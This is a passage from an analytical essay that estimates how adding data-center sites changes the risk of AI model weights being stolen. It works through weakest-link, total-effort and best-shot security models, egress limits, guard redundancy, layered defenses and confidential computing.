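The third calculation holds only if the sites fail independently. Lohn notes that large-scale attacks on a given target today, such as those by worms and networks of hijacked computers, typically all succeed or all fail, because they repeat the same technique. Similarly, when sites have similar defenses, a technique that fails at site 1 will probably fail at sites 2 to 5 as well, so five attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. A fault in software that all the sites share would also make them tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where either every site is breached or none is, the fleet's risk is 1%, the same as for a single site.

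AI may make attacks more independent of one another. Lohn's paper covers attacking agents that are creative enough to make each attempt different from the others, unlike human-written worms. It also covers attackers who learn, for whom the formula can understate the risk. Suppose that the 10% is the chance of beating a layer in one attempt, not over a whole year. A thief who has to beat both layers afresh each time will fail 99 times on average before succeeding. If a layer stays beaten once the thief has found a way through, the average drops to 18. A thief would have some of the same advantage if the developer built its sites alike, so that what worked at one also worked at the next.

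### Which version to use

However the risks at different sites are related, the chance of losing at least one copy can't be lower than the largest risk at any one site or higher than the sum of all the risks. For five sites at 1% each, the chance is between 1% and 5%. The strict version is at the bottom of this range, and the independent version is almost at the top.

Where the risk falls within that range depends largely on whether a new site gives thieves an additional attempt. Suppose all the thieves in the world can together make two serious attempts a year, and they target the two worst sites. The risk with five sites is 1.99%. A sixth site at 1% still adds nothing, because there are still only two attempts, while a sixth site at 3% adds 1.98 points. A group of outside hackers with limited staff might be like this. A dishonest technician at the sixth site is different, since that person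 has no access to the machines at the other five and gets a chance only because the developer opened a sixth. The third calculation is therefore close to right for insiders. For outsiders, the answer is probably somewhere between the strict version and the third, depending on how many groups are trying and how many attempts each can make. A developer with no reason to think the number of attempts would stay fixed should use the third.

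All three versions assume a thief who is willing to study individual sites. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, argues that most internet users come to no harm each year, though many are careless, because criminals who attack people en masse need to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. So carelessness that a determined attacker would exploit often does no harm. Model weights, by contrast, are kept at few sites, and each site holds a complete copy, so it can be worth a thief's effort to learn such details about every one.

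The versions are easy to confuse, partly because "the attacker will find the weakest link" is ambiguous. It may mean that the thief knows site 6 generally has poorer defenses than the others and goes there, which is the strict version. It may also mean that the thief knows which site happens to be open this week, perhaps because an engineer has switched something off by mistake. Such a thief needs only one attempt but gets the weights whenever any site is open, so the risk is 4.90%, the same as if thieves had tried every site.

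The argument that a sixth site is harmless because it is no worse than the others relies on the strict version of the model. It may hold for one particular thief, but it fails if the developer also expects several groups to probe the fleet all year. Another common mistake is to say that adding the 3% site "raises the risk to 3%", which leaves out the other five sites. If thieves try all six, the risk is 7.75%.

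The third formula can also overstate the risk. If the 1% comes from hiring a skilled team to attack each site and seeing how often it gets in, it is the chance of theft if a team that skilled attacks the site. The formula's result is then too high if only one such team exists and it has time to attack only one site.

### Waiting to see which link breaks

So far the defenses have been fixed for the year. Over a longer period, a developer could let thieves reveal the weak points and then repair them. Böhme and Moore (2010) found that this can be sensible in their model, the iterated weakest link.

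The defender owns something worth $1 million, which earns 5% in each round of the game, and faces 25 possible attacks. For each attack there is a defense, and the defender knows what it costs. The defender is less sure what each attack would cost the attacker. It expects the cheapest to cost $15,000, the next $16,000 and so on, but the true costs are scattered around these figures, so the fourth attack on its list may really be cheaper than the third. A number s measures how widely they scatter. Each round then goes as follows:

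1. The defender decides which defenses to buy.
2. The attacker, who knows the true costs, looks for the cheapest attack that the defender hasn't blocked, and carries it out if it is profitable.
3. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000 and shows where the weak point was.
4. The defender can block that attack in the next round, and the attacker moves on to the next cheapest.

If there is no uncertainty, the defender buys 11 defenses at the start and never suffers an attack. The number 11 makes sense if the attacker gains about as much as the defender loses, since the eleventh attack costs $25,000 and the twelfth costs $26,000, which is more than it would bring in. With uncertainty, the results depend on whether the defender has only one chance to buy defenses or can add more later:

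| Uncertainty (s) | One chance: defenses bought | One chance: rounds with an attack | Can add later: defenses bought at the start | Can add later: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At s = 1, the defender who can wait buys fewer defenses and suffers more than twice as many attacks, but gets a better return on its security spending (52.8% against 31.2%) because it doesn't pay to block attacks that turn out to be too expensive for anyone to try. At s = 4, a defender with only one chance knows so little about where to spend its money that it doesn't defend at all, while one who can wait finds it worthwhile to buy seven defenses and add others as attacks show they are needed. Böhme and Moore suggest that some of the breaches in the news may therefore be side effects of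 a reasonable strategy.

Their real example is British payment cards. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected, once shops checked a chip and PIN instead of a signature. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and to purchases where nobody sees the card, more quickly than the banks had expected. Many banks then started giving customers devices that check the PIN for online payments too.

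Waiting can be cheaper, as in this smaller invented case. A shop has five doors, and one has a faulty lock, but the owner doesn't know which. A new lock costs $3,000 and a burglary costs $10,000. Replacing every lock costs $15,000. Waiting for a burglar to find the faulty one and then replacing it costs $13,000, so the owner should wait. If the burglary would cost $1 million, the owner should replace all five locks.

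Weight theft is like the million-dollar burglary, but worse in one respect. In Böhme and Moore's game, the defender loses 2.5% of the asset's value in a successful attack, but still owns the asset and can protect it better in the next round. A thief who gets model weights has all of them, and if the developer then strengthens the site, it is protecting copies of what the thief already has.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) reached a similar result with a different model. Its defender moves budget toward the routes that attackers have used. Over enough rounds, attackers get almost as poor a return as they would against the best fixed defense planned in advance with complete knowledge. The result requires that no single attack be catastrophic. A theft of credit card numbers, for example, harms a business but doesn't end it. The defender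 must also be able to see what attackers have done and move its budget without penalty.

The theft of weights violates the condition about catastrophe and may violate the others. Moving the budget into buildings and hardware is slow. Securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. And if the first theft goes unnoticed, the developer learns nothing from it.

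Two parts of the argument still hold. The first is that developers replace their models often, so a repair after one theft may protect the next model. If the stolen model is soon out of date, the theft looks more like a large loss in one round for the developer than the end of the game. The thief could still harm other people with the model in the meantime, and Böhme and Moore warn that a strategy that is rational for the defender can leave costs for everyone else.

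A developer can learn from the failure of a single layer, because the weights are still safe if the other layer holds. In the example fleet, this should happen about 0.9 times a year (five sites, two layers each, with a 10% chance that one fails and a 90% chance that the other holds). Thefts happen 0.05 times a year, so there are about 18 harmless failures to learn from for every theft. To notice and repair them, the developer needs logs that reveal a failure even when nothing has been stolen. If it can pay testers to break in, it should do that rather than wait for thieves to expose weaknesses.

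### Hoepman's objection

In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Jaap-Henk Hoepman, a computer scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, rejects the saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link. He argues that well-designed secure systems are never chains, because engineers build in redundancy, as they do with bridges that stay up when a screw breaks and planes that can land after losing an engine. A house with a burglar alarm as well as locks is only as weak as its weakest lock and its alarm combined. He prefers to compare security to a wall that attackers shoot at. Some holes are big enough to crawl through, but attackers usually need to make several.

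This is a good objection to the idea that one broken lock means a successful burglary, and the example fleet already allows for it by giving every site two layers. An additional site still adds risk. Suppose a house has five doors and one alarm, and each lock and the alarm fail 10% of the time. A burglar who tries every door succeeds 4.1% of the time. The alarm makes each door much less dangerous, but adding a sixth door with the same kind of lock still raises the burglar's chance of success to 4.7%.

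Hoepman's best example, an electronic purse system, is about what happens after the defenses fail. People carry money on a smart card and spend it at card readers in shops. Suppose a criminal breaks the card's protection and copies it or gives it a false balance. The system records every transaction, so its software can spot a card that has spent more than it ever held, or one that turns up in two distant places at about the same time. The operator adds the card's number to a blacklist and sends the list to all the readers, which then refuse the card. The criminal can keep spending only for a short while, so the operator loses a limited amount of money.

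The fleet has no equivalent of the card reader. A false balance on a card has no value until the criminal spends it at a machine the operator controls. A thief can use stolen weights immediately on their own machines, which don't report to the developer or check a blacklist. The operator of the purse system also loses money gradually, with a record of each loss, whereas a developer loses the whole model at once.

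Detection helps the fleet only if it happens before the thief has a complete copy. If the copy is encrypted, the developer can still refuse to release the key. Slowing the thief down also gives the defender more time to detect the theft. Lohn calls this a delay strategy, in which every defense can be beatable as long as beating it takes long enough for somebody to notice. If the defender detects intruders at a constant rate λ, the probability that an intruder goes unnoticed for a time τ is e^(−λτ).

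Suppose the developer has about a 10% chance per day of noticing that someone is copying data out of a site. A thief copying the two-terabyte file over a fast connection needs only four and a half hours, and finishes unnoticed 98% of the time. If a limit on outgoing data stretches the copying to eighteen days, the thief succeeds about one time in six.

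## Estimating the risk of a new site with the total-effort model

In the weakest-link calculations, adding a sixth site either raised the fleet's risk or left it unchanged. Under total effort, a new site can lower the risk because it brings more guards, engineers and perhaps money, and everyone's work counts toward the same total. But economists write "total effort" as either a sum or an average, and that choice can determine whether the new site lowers or raises the risk.

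### Sum or average

Varian used the sum. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, divided it by the number of participants, which keeps the result between 0 and 1:

H = (e1 + e2 + ... + eN) / N

Here ei is participant i's protection, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and an attack succeeds with probability 1 − H. In the example fleet, a site with a 1% yearly chance of losing its copy has a protection of 0.99. Five such sites average 0.99, so the fleet's risk is 1%, and adding a sixth identical site leaves it at 1%. Adding the 3% site instead, with a protection of 0.97, lowers the average to 0.9867 and raises the risk to 1.33%.

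These figures are correct for a thief who makes one attempt a year at a site picked at random. This thief has a one-in-six chance of picking the weak site, whereas the well-informed thief of the strict weakest-link model always picks it and succeeds 3% of the time. Against the random thief, a very secure sixth site, at 0.1%, would lower the risk from 1% to 0.85% despite the extra copy to steal, because it would draw some attempts away from worse sites. The risk falls this way only if the number of attempts stays fixed.

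According to Grossklags and colleagues, the average level of protection matters when an attacker wants to take over most of a network's machines one by one, for instance to collect a building plan that is spread across a company's computers and is worth much more complete than in pieces. Someone stealing model weights doesn't need to do this, because every site holds the whole model.

To get a yearly chance of theft from a sum, we need a curve that turns effort into risk. A simple one is

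risk = e^(−effort)

Each extra unit of effort then removes about 63% of the remaining risk, and a site with no effort is sure to lose its copy. A site with a 1% risk of theft has about 4.6 units. Adding the efforts of the five sites gives 23 units and a risk of one in ten billion, and including the sixth lowers the risk to one in a trillion. These estimates are absurd because adding efforts on this curve multiplies the risks, as if the thief had to break into every site. Guards in Ohio don't protect the copy in Ireland, so the sites' efforts shouldn't be added together.

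### Work that protects every copy

Some of the security work does belong in a total-effort model. If staff at site 2 write a report on what intruders tried there, staff at site 6 can use it without repeating the work. Sites can also share rules that trigger alarms in monitoring software, and fixes to software they all run.

Other shared work has to be divided among the sites, so it depends on the average contribution per site. If ten analysts watch the logs of five sites, there are two analysts per site. A sixth site that contributes two more analysts keeps the ratio at two, and one that contributes none lowers it to 1.67. Patching involves both kinds of work, because an engineer writes a fix once but somebody has to install it at each site, often on machines that are busy serving users.

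When the sites' efforts truly add up, a new site can lower the fleet's risk. In the example fleet, suppose the second layer, the limits on outgoing data, depends entirely on tools that the five sites build together, each contributing equally. The layer fails 10% of the time, which corresponds to 2.3 units of effort on the curve above. If a sixth site contributes the same amount, the total rises to 2.76 units and the layer fails only 6.3% of the time at every site. Each site's risk falls from 1% to 0.63%, and the fleet's risk falls from 4.90% to 3.73%, even though there is one more copy of the weights.

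In this example, the sixth site has to contribute only about 40% as much work on the tools as the others to keep the fleet's risk from rising. If the weaker site, whose login controls fail 30% of the time, contributed a full share, the fleet's risk would be 4.95%, so its work on the tools would almost exactly make up for its poor login controls.

A new host may well have good security engineers, but they probably won't spend all their time on tools for the whole fleet, and the host may be tempted to leave that work to others.

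### The same budget for six sites

In the opposite case, the security budget doesn't grow when the developer adds a site. Five sites with a 1% risk of theft each have about 23 units of effort in total. Spread over six sites, that is 3.84 units each, and the risk at each site rises to 2.15%. Thieves need only one copy of the weights, so if they try every site and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 4.90% to 12.25%.

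This calculation combines two of the models. The sites share one budget, as in the total-effort model, while thefts follow the weakest-link model. A developer that inspected only the new site would miss most of the increase in risk, which comes from the old sites. Cutting their budgets by itself raises the fleet's risk to 10.3%, and opening the sixth site adds the remaining 1.9 points.

Spending less on the new site to protect the old ones doesn't help much. If the developer leaves the sixth site at 3% and splits the rest of the budget equally among the other five, the fleet's risk is 12.4%. To keep the fleet's risk at 4.90%, the developer would have to spend about 25% more. Of that increase, 20 percentage points would keep each of the six sites at 1%, and the other five points would offset the risk from the additional copy.

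The size of the jump depends heavily on the curve, which I chose because it is simple. Economists call such curves security breach functions, and Grossklags and colleagues cite work by Gordon and Loeb, and by Hausken, on how the shape affects what an organization should spend. In this table, each site starts at 1% and the fleet at 4.90%, and the developer then divides the same budget among six sites (x is the effort at a site):

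| Risk at a site | Each of six sites | Fleet with six sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + x) | 1.20% | 7.0% |
| 1/(1 + x)² | 1.38% | 8.0% |
| 0.2 × e^(−x) | 1.65% | 9.5% |
| e^(−x) | 2.15% | 12.3% |
| e^(−x²) | 4.08% | 22.1% |

On the first curve, early spending removes most of the risk, so a site can lose a sixth of its budget without becoming much riskier. The third curve is the same as the fourth except that an undefended site has a 20% yearly chance of theft instead of a certainty, which may be more realistic. On the last curve, the later units of effort reduce risk the most, so cutting them raises it sharply. Every curve gives a higher risk than the 5.85% that the fleet would have if the sixth site were funded with additional money.

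Real budgets also don't divide smoothly among sites. Suppose the developer employs 25 guards, five at each of five sites, to keep one person on duty at each site at all times. Four guards working 40 hours each cover only 160 of the 168 hours in a week. If the developer adds a sixth site without hiring more guards, one site can keep five guards and the others get four each. Those five sites then each have nobody on duty for eight hours a week, even if no guard is ever ill or on vacation.

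Some spending, however, doesn't have to be divided among sites. If half of each site's effort comes from software that the developer has already paid for and can install anywhere, a new site thins out only the other half. On the curve e^(−x), each site's risk would then be 1.47% and the fleet's 8.5%. To work out its marginal risk, a developer therefore needs to know both its total security budget and how much of that budget goes on things that every site can use at once.

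### Limits on outgoing data

Dividing a fixed total among more sites sometimes makes each site safer. Developers can limit how much data leaves a site. If only 10 GB leaves, a thief can't have taken more than 10 GB of anything, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is about defending against the most capable attackers, recommends setting the limit according to the size of the model and enforcing it in hardware, so that it holds even when nobody notices the theft. Such a limit would probably cover a whole data center, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

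The limit can't be zero, because users need their answers. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 GB and the developer has to let 800 GB a day out to serve everyone. If it divides this allowance equally among its sites, and has a 10% chance per day of noticing a thief, the times are:

| Sites | Allowance per site per day | Days to copy the weights from one site | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
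| 1 | 800 GB | 1.25 | 88% |
| 5 | 160 GB | 6.25 | 52% |
| 6 | 133 GB | 7.5 | 45% |

Compressing the weights shortens these times. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that thieves could compress weights much more than developers normally do.

So the sixth site slows theft at every site but also gives thieves another place to get in, and with these numbers the two effects nearly cancel. If thieves are equally likely to get into any site, the expected number of completed thefts is proportional to 5 × 52% with five sites and 6 × 45% with six, an increase of about 5%. The sixth site reduces the overall risk only if the developer has more than roughly a 14% chance of noticing a thief each day.

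All this assumes that the developer lowers the limits at the old sites when the new one opens, and it may have good reasons not to. Developers usually add sites because they have more users. If traffic grows by a fifth, six sites need 160 GB a day each, as five did before. If the service must survive the loss of a site, the other sites also need room for its traffic. With five sites, any four must be able to carry all 800 GB, so each needs 200 GB. With six sites and the same traffic, each needs 160 GB, and the copying time rises from 5 days to 6.25. Splitting the allowance does nothing to stop a thief with an administrator account that works everywhere, because the thief can use every site's allowance at once.

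The developer could also lower the limits without adding a copy. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text is easier to compress than weights, so the developer could compress the answers before sending them out. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the protected area. If measures like these cut the traffic from 800 GB a day to 200 GB, copying the weights from a single site would take five days instead of 1.25.

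### Attackers who face everyone's effort

Another argument for the total-effort model concerns the attacker's finances. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, by Florêncio and Herley, argues that a criminal who attacks people en masse faces the sum of everyone's efforts, even when many individuals are careless.

Suppose a scammer spends $1,000 on emailing a million people and gets $100 from each person who falls for the scam. With twenty victims, it brings in $2,000 and is worth repeating. If people in general become more careful and only nine fall for it, it brings in $900, and the scammer gives up. People's combined care, not any one person's, also protects the nine who would have fallen for it next time, though they are as careless as ever.

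Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states the condition for a profitable attack as E{G} > C. The average gain, counting failed attacks, has to exceed the average cost, including the work of finding victims and turning stolen access into money. Some attacks, such as mass emails, cost hardly any more when the number of targets doubles, but when an attack needs work on each target, the criminal has to choose targets well. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit. The criminal then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the people worth attacking as among everyone else. Such a sign is hard to find. Mammograms, after decades of work, give a positive result only about 14 times as often in women with cancer as in women without it.

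Model weights are a different kind of target because their value is both visible and highly concentrated. It is widely known which companies have the best models, and each site holds weights that were very expensive to make. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that criminals who put work into each target need value of this kind. Wealth is concentrated in this way, so they go after the few people who have a lot of it and ignore the vast majority. If the weights are worth $500 million to a thief, a 1% chance of getting them is worth $5 million, so an attack that costs less than that is profitable on average. AI agents could also make attacks cheaper.

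There are also too few sites for thieves to overlook any of them. Herley limits the argument to criminals who want money, and a government that wants a model for its own use doesn't need to make a profit. Herley also accepts that trying to block every attack can be appropriate in high-assurance settings.

Some of the argument does carry over to criminal gangs. Much of Herley's case is that access is hard to turn into money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, for example, so many stolen passwords are worth little. A gang with stolen weights would need either a lot of chips to run them, which a rival developer already has, or a buyer willing to take the risk, so the weights may be worth far less to the gang than they cost to train.

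### When more guards mean less security

In all the calculations so far, adding a defender has never made security worse. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts told Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the plants less secure. His argument has three parts.

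The first is that an additional protector can also be an additional danger. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine can keep the plane flying if the first one stops, but each extra engine might also catch fire and bring the plane down. Similarly, an extra guard might work for the other side.

Extra guards can add to the insider threat. Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that the Indian government put more security staff at Indira Gandhi's residence after she received death threats in 1984. Two of her bodyguards then killed her, and one of them was a recent addition. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

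The second part is shirking, where people do less because they expect others to do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects this is why NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed with switches installed upside down after more than 100 people had reviewed it. A closer parallel to a fleet is the case of Nidal Hasan, an army officer who shot dead thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that Hasan had been emailing a suspected terrorist, and Bunn and Sagan report that each office thought the other was monitoring the emails, when neither was. Analysts at six sites who all receive the same alert could easily make the same mistake unless one of them is assigned to handle it.

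Third, people who feel safer take more risks. Norman gives the example of drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. A developer might accept a poor site because a good central team will be watching it.

How much these effects matter is a question of numbers, and nobody has good ones. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, shows how much depends on the assumptions. Sagan's illustration of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn thought it more plausible that each addition would multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or perhaps 0.95. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the whole force succeeds this often:

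| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The first column collapses because, once there are six guards, none of them is doing anything. Bunn objects that many facilities around the world have large guard forces, whose managers evidently don't think a handful of guards is the limit.

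More guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might have stayed to fight, and it could also keep two people present wherever one traitor could cause a disaster. But Bunn reports evidence that when the plants had to expand security quickly after 2001, guards worked longer hours and background checks became less thorough. A developer opening sites quickly could have the same problems.

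Ghaffarzadegan turned Sagan's three ideas into a computer simulation. When the capacity to vet and supervise guards was fixed, security at first improved as the force grew, then declined before reaching the target. Shirking made this worse. Overconfidence did not cause a decline by itself, but it meant a traitor could do more damage.

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models shirking as a choice. Each of n people watches for an error, misses it with probability θ, and incurs a penalty B if everybody misses it. Watching more carefully lowers θ but takes more effort. Since each person relies on the others, θ rises as the team grows, and the chance that everyone misses the error may go up or down depending on how the effort required changes with θ.

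Suppose the chance of a disaster is θ = e^(−effort), the same curve we used for the budget, and each unit of effort costs k. Each person then keeps adding effort until the chance of a disaster is k/B, which doesn't depend on n. If the penalty B is 100 times the cost of a unit of effort, the chance is 1% with two watchers or with twenty, because the others cut their effort by exactly as much as the newcomers add.

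Cheng's watchers choose how hard they work, whereas a developer can assign shifts, check the logs and dismiss people. So the result is a reason to worry about teams that nobody supervises closely, which may include a pool of analysts working for several companies.

Sagan's first point applies even to a well-supervised fleet. In the example of the shared tools, the sixth site lowered the fleet's risk by about 1.2 percentage points. Suppose its staff need administrator accounts that work at every site to achieve this, and each account holder adds a 0.05% yearly chance of theft, by turning dishonest or losing control of the account. About 25 account holders would cancel the gain. The developer could keep most of it if the accounts let staff write tools but not install anything without a second person's approval.

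Bunn suggested settling the numbers by testing them. American nuclear plants already held exercises in which mock attackers tried to get in, and the results could show how guard forces of different sizes perform. A developer could likewise hire testers to attack sites with different numbers of staff, which would give it some evidence about the curve that the budget calculation depends on. But guards are unlikely to shirk when they know they are being tested, so the exercises would tend to miss one of the effects that Sagan described.

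## Estimating the risk of a new site with the best-shot model

In the best-shot model only the greatest effort counts, so the fleet would be as safe as its safest site:

R = min(p1, p2, ..., pn)

The example fleet's risk is then 1%, and adding a sixth site that is as secure as the rest or weaker leaves it at 1%. If the sixth site had a risk of 0.1%, the fleet's risk would fall to 0.1%, and removing the guards from the other five sites would not raise it.

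This is wrong for theft, because a thief has no reason to go near the vault. If thieves try every site and the attempts are independent, the vault raises the fleet's risk from 4.90% to 5.00%. One country's interceptor protects everyone from an asteroid because there is only one asteroid to stop, but stopping a thief at site 6 doesn't stop another thief at site 2.

The best-shot model does fit the risk of an outage, because users can get answers as long as one site is working. If each of the five sites is down 1% of the time, independently, all five are down together for about three milliseconds a year. Cloud engineers therefore think of an extra region as a safety measure. It does reduce the risk of an outage, but it also adds another place where the weights could be stolen.

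Best shot applies to theft only where the thief can't avoid the strongest defense by going somewhere else.

### Layers within a site

The best-shot model applies most obviously to the layers of defense at a single site. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If the layers fail independently, adding a third layer that fails 10% of the time cuts a site's risk from 1% to 0.1%.

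This is more generous than Varian's formula, in which only the highest wall counts:

| Layers at a site | Only the best layer counts | Layers fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| One at 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two at 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Three at 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| One at 10%, one at 5% | 5% | 0.5% |

The middle column is correct if any thief who can beat the best layer can also beat the others. It gives the worst case, because the chance that every layer fails can't be higher than the chance that the best one does. So the economists' formula, taken literally, is pessimistic about layers, although it was optimistic about sites.

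On the independent version, a third layer at all five sites cuts the fleet's risk from 4.90% to 0.50%. The developer could then open 45 more sites of the same quality before the risk got back to about where it started (4.88%). One layer that fails 10% of the time therefore offsets ten times as many sites, and one that fails 20% of the time offsets five times as many. (For attackers who choose their target, a common measure counts a site with L layers as 1/L of an exposed site, which is a much milder discount.)

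Every site needs the extra layer, though. If the first five sites have three layers and the sixth has only two, the fleet's risk is 1.49%, and about two thirds of it comes from the sixth site.

### Many attempts

When the risk is small, Lohn's 2026 formula for N attempts against n layers with failure rate p, L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N, rearranges to

N ≈ L / p^n

which is the number of attempts a developer can withstand at a given risk. Each new layer multiplies that number by 1/p, so even poor layers add up. Lohn calculates that ten layers, each failing 43% of the time, keep the risk at 0.1% against five attempts. By the same formula, about 25 such layers would do so against a million.

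A new site raises N, because it gives thieves another place to try. Suppose each site faces 20 independent attempts a year, and 10% is now the chance that a layer fails in a single attempt:

| Layers at each site | Five sites (N = 100) | Six sites (N = 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 70% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Adding the sixth site increases the number of attempts, N, by a fifth, while each added layer of defense cuts the success rate of every attempt by a factor of ten. If AI makes attacks cheap and varied enough that N grows a hundredfold, two more layers would offset the increase.

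Treating every layer at a site as average is a cautious shortcut. The weaker sixth site has one layer that fails 30% of the time and one that fails 10%, so the chance that both fail is 3%. Two layers at the average of 20% would give 4%.

### Layers as delays

In Lohn's delay strategy, layers only slow the thief down. A thief who needs time τ for each of n layers gets through them all unnoticed with probability e^(−λτn), where λ is again the defender's rate of detection. If a layer takes as long to beat as the defender typically takes to notice the thief (λτ = 1), it is equivalent to a layer that fails 37% of the time. If AI makes thieves and defenders faster by the same factor, λτ doesn't change, but each thief has time for more attempts in a year.

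In an earlier paper, *Defense in Depth* (2019), Lohn worked out how many layers this takes when the defender keeps repairing them. Suppose a thief needs three days to find and beat each layer, and the developer needs ten days to notice and repair a broken one. The number of broken layers rises until repairs keep pace, and levels off at 10/3, or about 3.3. With four layers, one is usually still intact. With only two, the developer would have to notice and repair a break in under six days. These are averages, and a thief will sometimes be faster.

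Layers are worth less against an attacker who learns, and who needs only about 18 failed attempts to beat two layers at 10%. What matters is whether the defender notices one of them. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of giving the thief away:

| Site | Chance that a learning thief gets through unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Two layers at 10% | 15% |
| A third layer at 10% | 5.8% |
| Two layers at 5% | 1.8% |
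| Two layers at 10%, with detection at 20% per attempt | 1.8% |

The third layer now cuts the risk by a factor of about 2.6 instead of ten. Doubling the chance of detection cuts it by a factor of more than eight, so better logs at the existing sites are an attractive alternative to another layer. In Lohn's example, with a 5% detection rate and 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to beat, the chance that even one of 100,000 attackers gets through is under 5%. But he assumes that the defender can tell from the logs which layers the thief had broken, and then repairs all of them.

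### One barrier in front of every copy

A defense can also stand in front of the whole fleet. Suppose the developer encrypts the weights and runs a service that gives the key only to approved machines. At any site, a thief then has to beat this barrier as well as the site's own two layers. If the barrier fails with probability b over the year, the fleet's risk is

R = b × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

With b at 10%, the risk for five sites is 0.49%, almost the same as with a separate third layer at each site (0.50%). But with a thousand sites, separate third layers would leave a 63% chance of theft, while the single barrier would hold it to 10%. The best-shot model applies across sites here, so the fleet's risk can't exceed the barrier's chance of failing.

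The closest thing to such a barrier today is *confidential computing*, in which a chip works on data inside an area of memory that the rest of the machine can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to serve a model this way. The steps are roughly these:

1. The developer encrypts the weights. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
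2. The developer and the host inspect the program that will load and run the model. It contains no secrets, so both can read its code. Each can also build the program from that code and check that the results match.
3. The host starts the program in a protected area of the machine. The hardware prevents everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from reading that area's memory, and debugging tools don't work there.
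4. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs a document that contains it, along with a new public key. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message that only this copy of the program can open. This step is called *attestation*.
5. A key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If they match, it locks the key to the weights with the program's public key and sends it over.
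6. The program decrypts the weights, passes them to the AI chips over an encrypted link, and starts answering users. The chips have protected memory of their own.

In this design, an attacker can control everything outside the protected area and still fail. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the attacks it should stop, such as an administrator reading the program's memory or a thief copying unencrypted weights from a disk. It should also stop people with privileged access to the network, the storage or the data center. This is a much better layer of defense against a technician at the host than a rule that forbids technicians to look at the weights.

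The same document lists what the protection doesn't cover. A bug in the program that runs the model could still leak the weights, as could a dishonest administrator of the key service. The document also excludes physical attacks and side channels, where hardware leaks information through things like timing. A thief who copies the encrypted weights today may be able to read them if someone later steals the key.

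How well the weights are protected depends heavily on who runs the key service. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the company could then use it to decrypt the weights, and so could a thief who took over the developer's administrator account. The developer can instead run the service on its own machines, which is harder to build well, or put it inside the protected area, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require. In the dispute over whether a host could take Anthropic's weights, this kind of barrier would count as protection against the host's management only if the host controlled neither the key service nor the hardware that signs the attestation.

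A developer can also keep the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. That shortens the time in which a thief can request the key, but someone has to switch the service on whenever a site restarts its machines.

### How ready it is in 2026

Companies already sell confidential computing, but mostly to protect customers' data rather than model weights. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported that Cohere offers a service in which neither Cohere nor the cloud company can see customers' data. Protecting the weights needs its own design, and a service can protect either without the other. A developer that buys "confidential inference" for a new site therefore has to check whether it protects the weights, customers' data or both.

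*AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 research agenda, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance for AI security. It mentions work by Microsoft with OpenAI and by Amazon with Anthropic to bring the technology into everyday use, but says a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and working systems. According to *CloakLM*, most AI models answer users without confidential computing.

One reason is speed, though estimates differ. *CloakLM* puts the added delay at about 10 to 20%. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), looks at the encrypted link between the processor and the AI chip, and gives a delay of under 7% for a small model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. Larger models do more calculation for each piece of data that crosses the link, so encrypting it slows them proportionally less.

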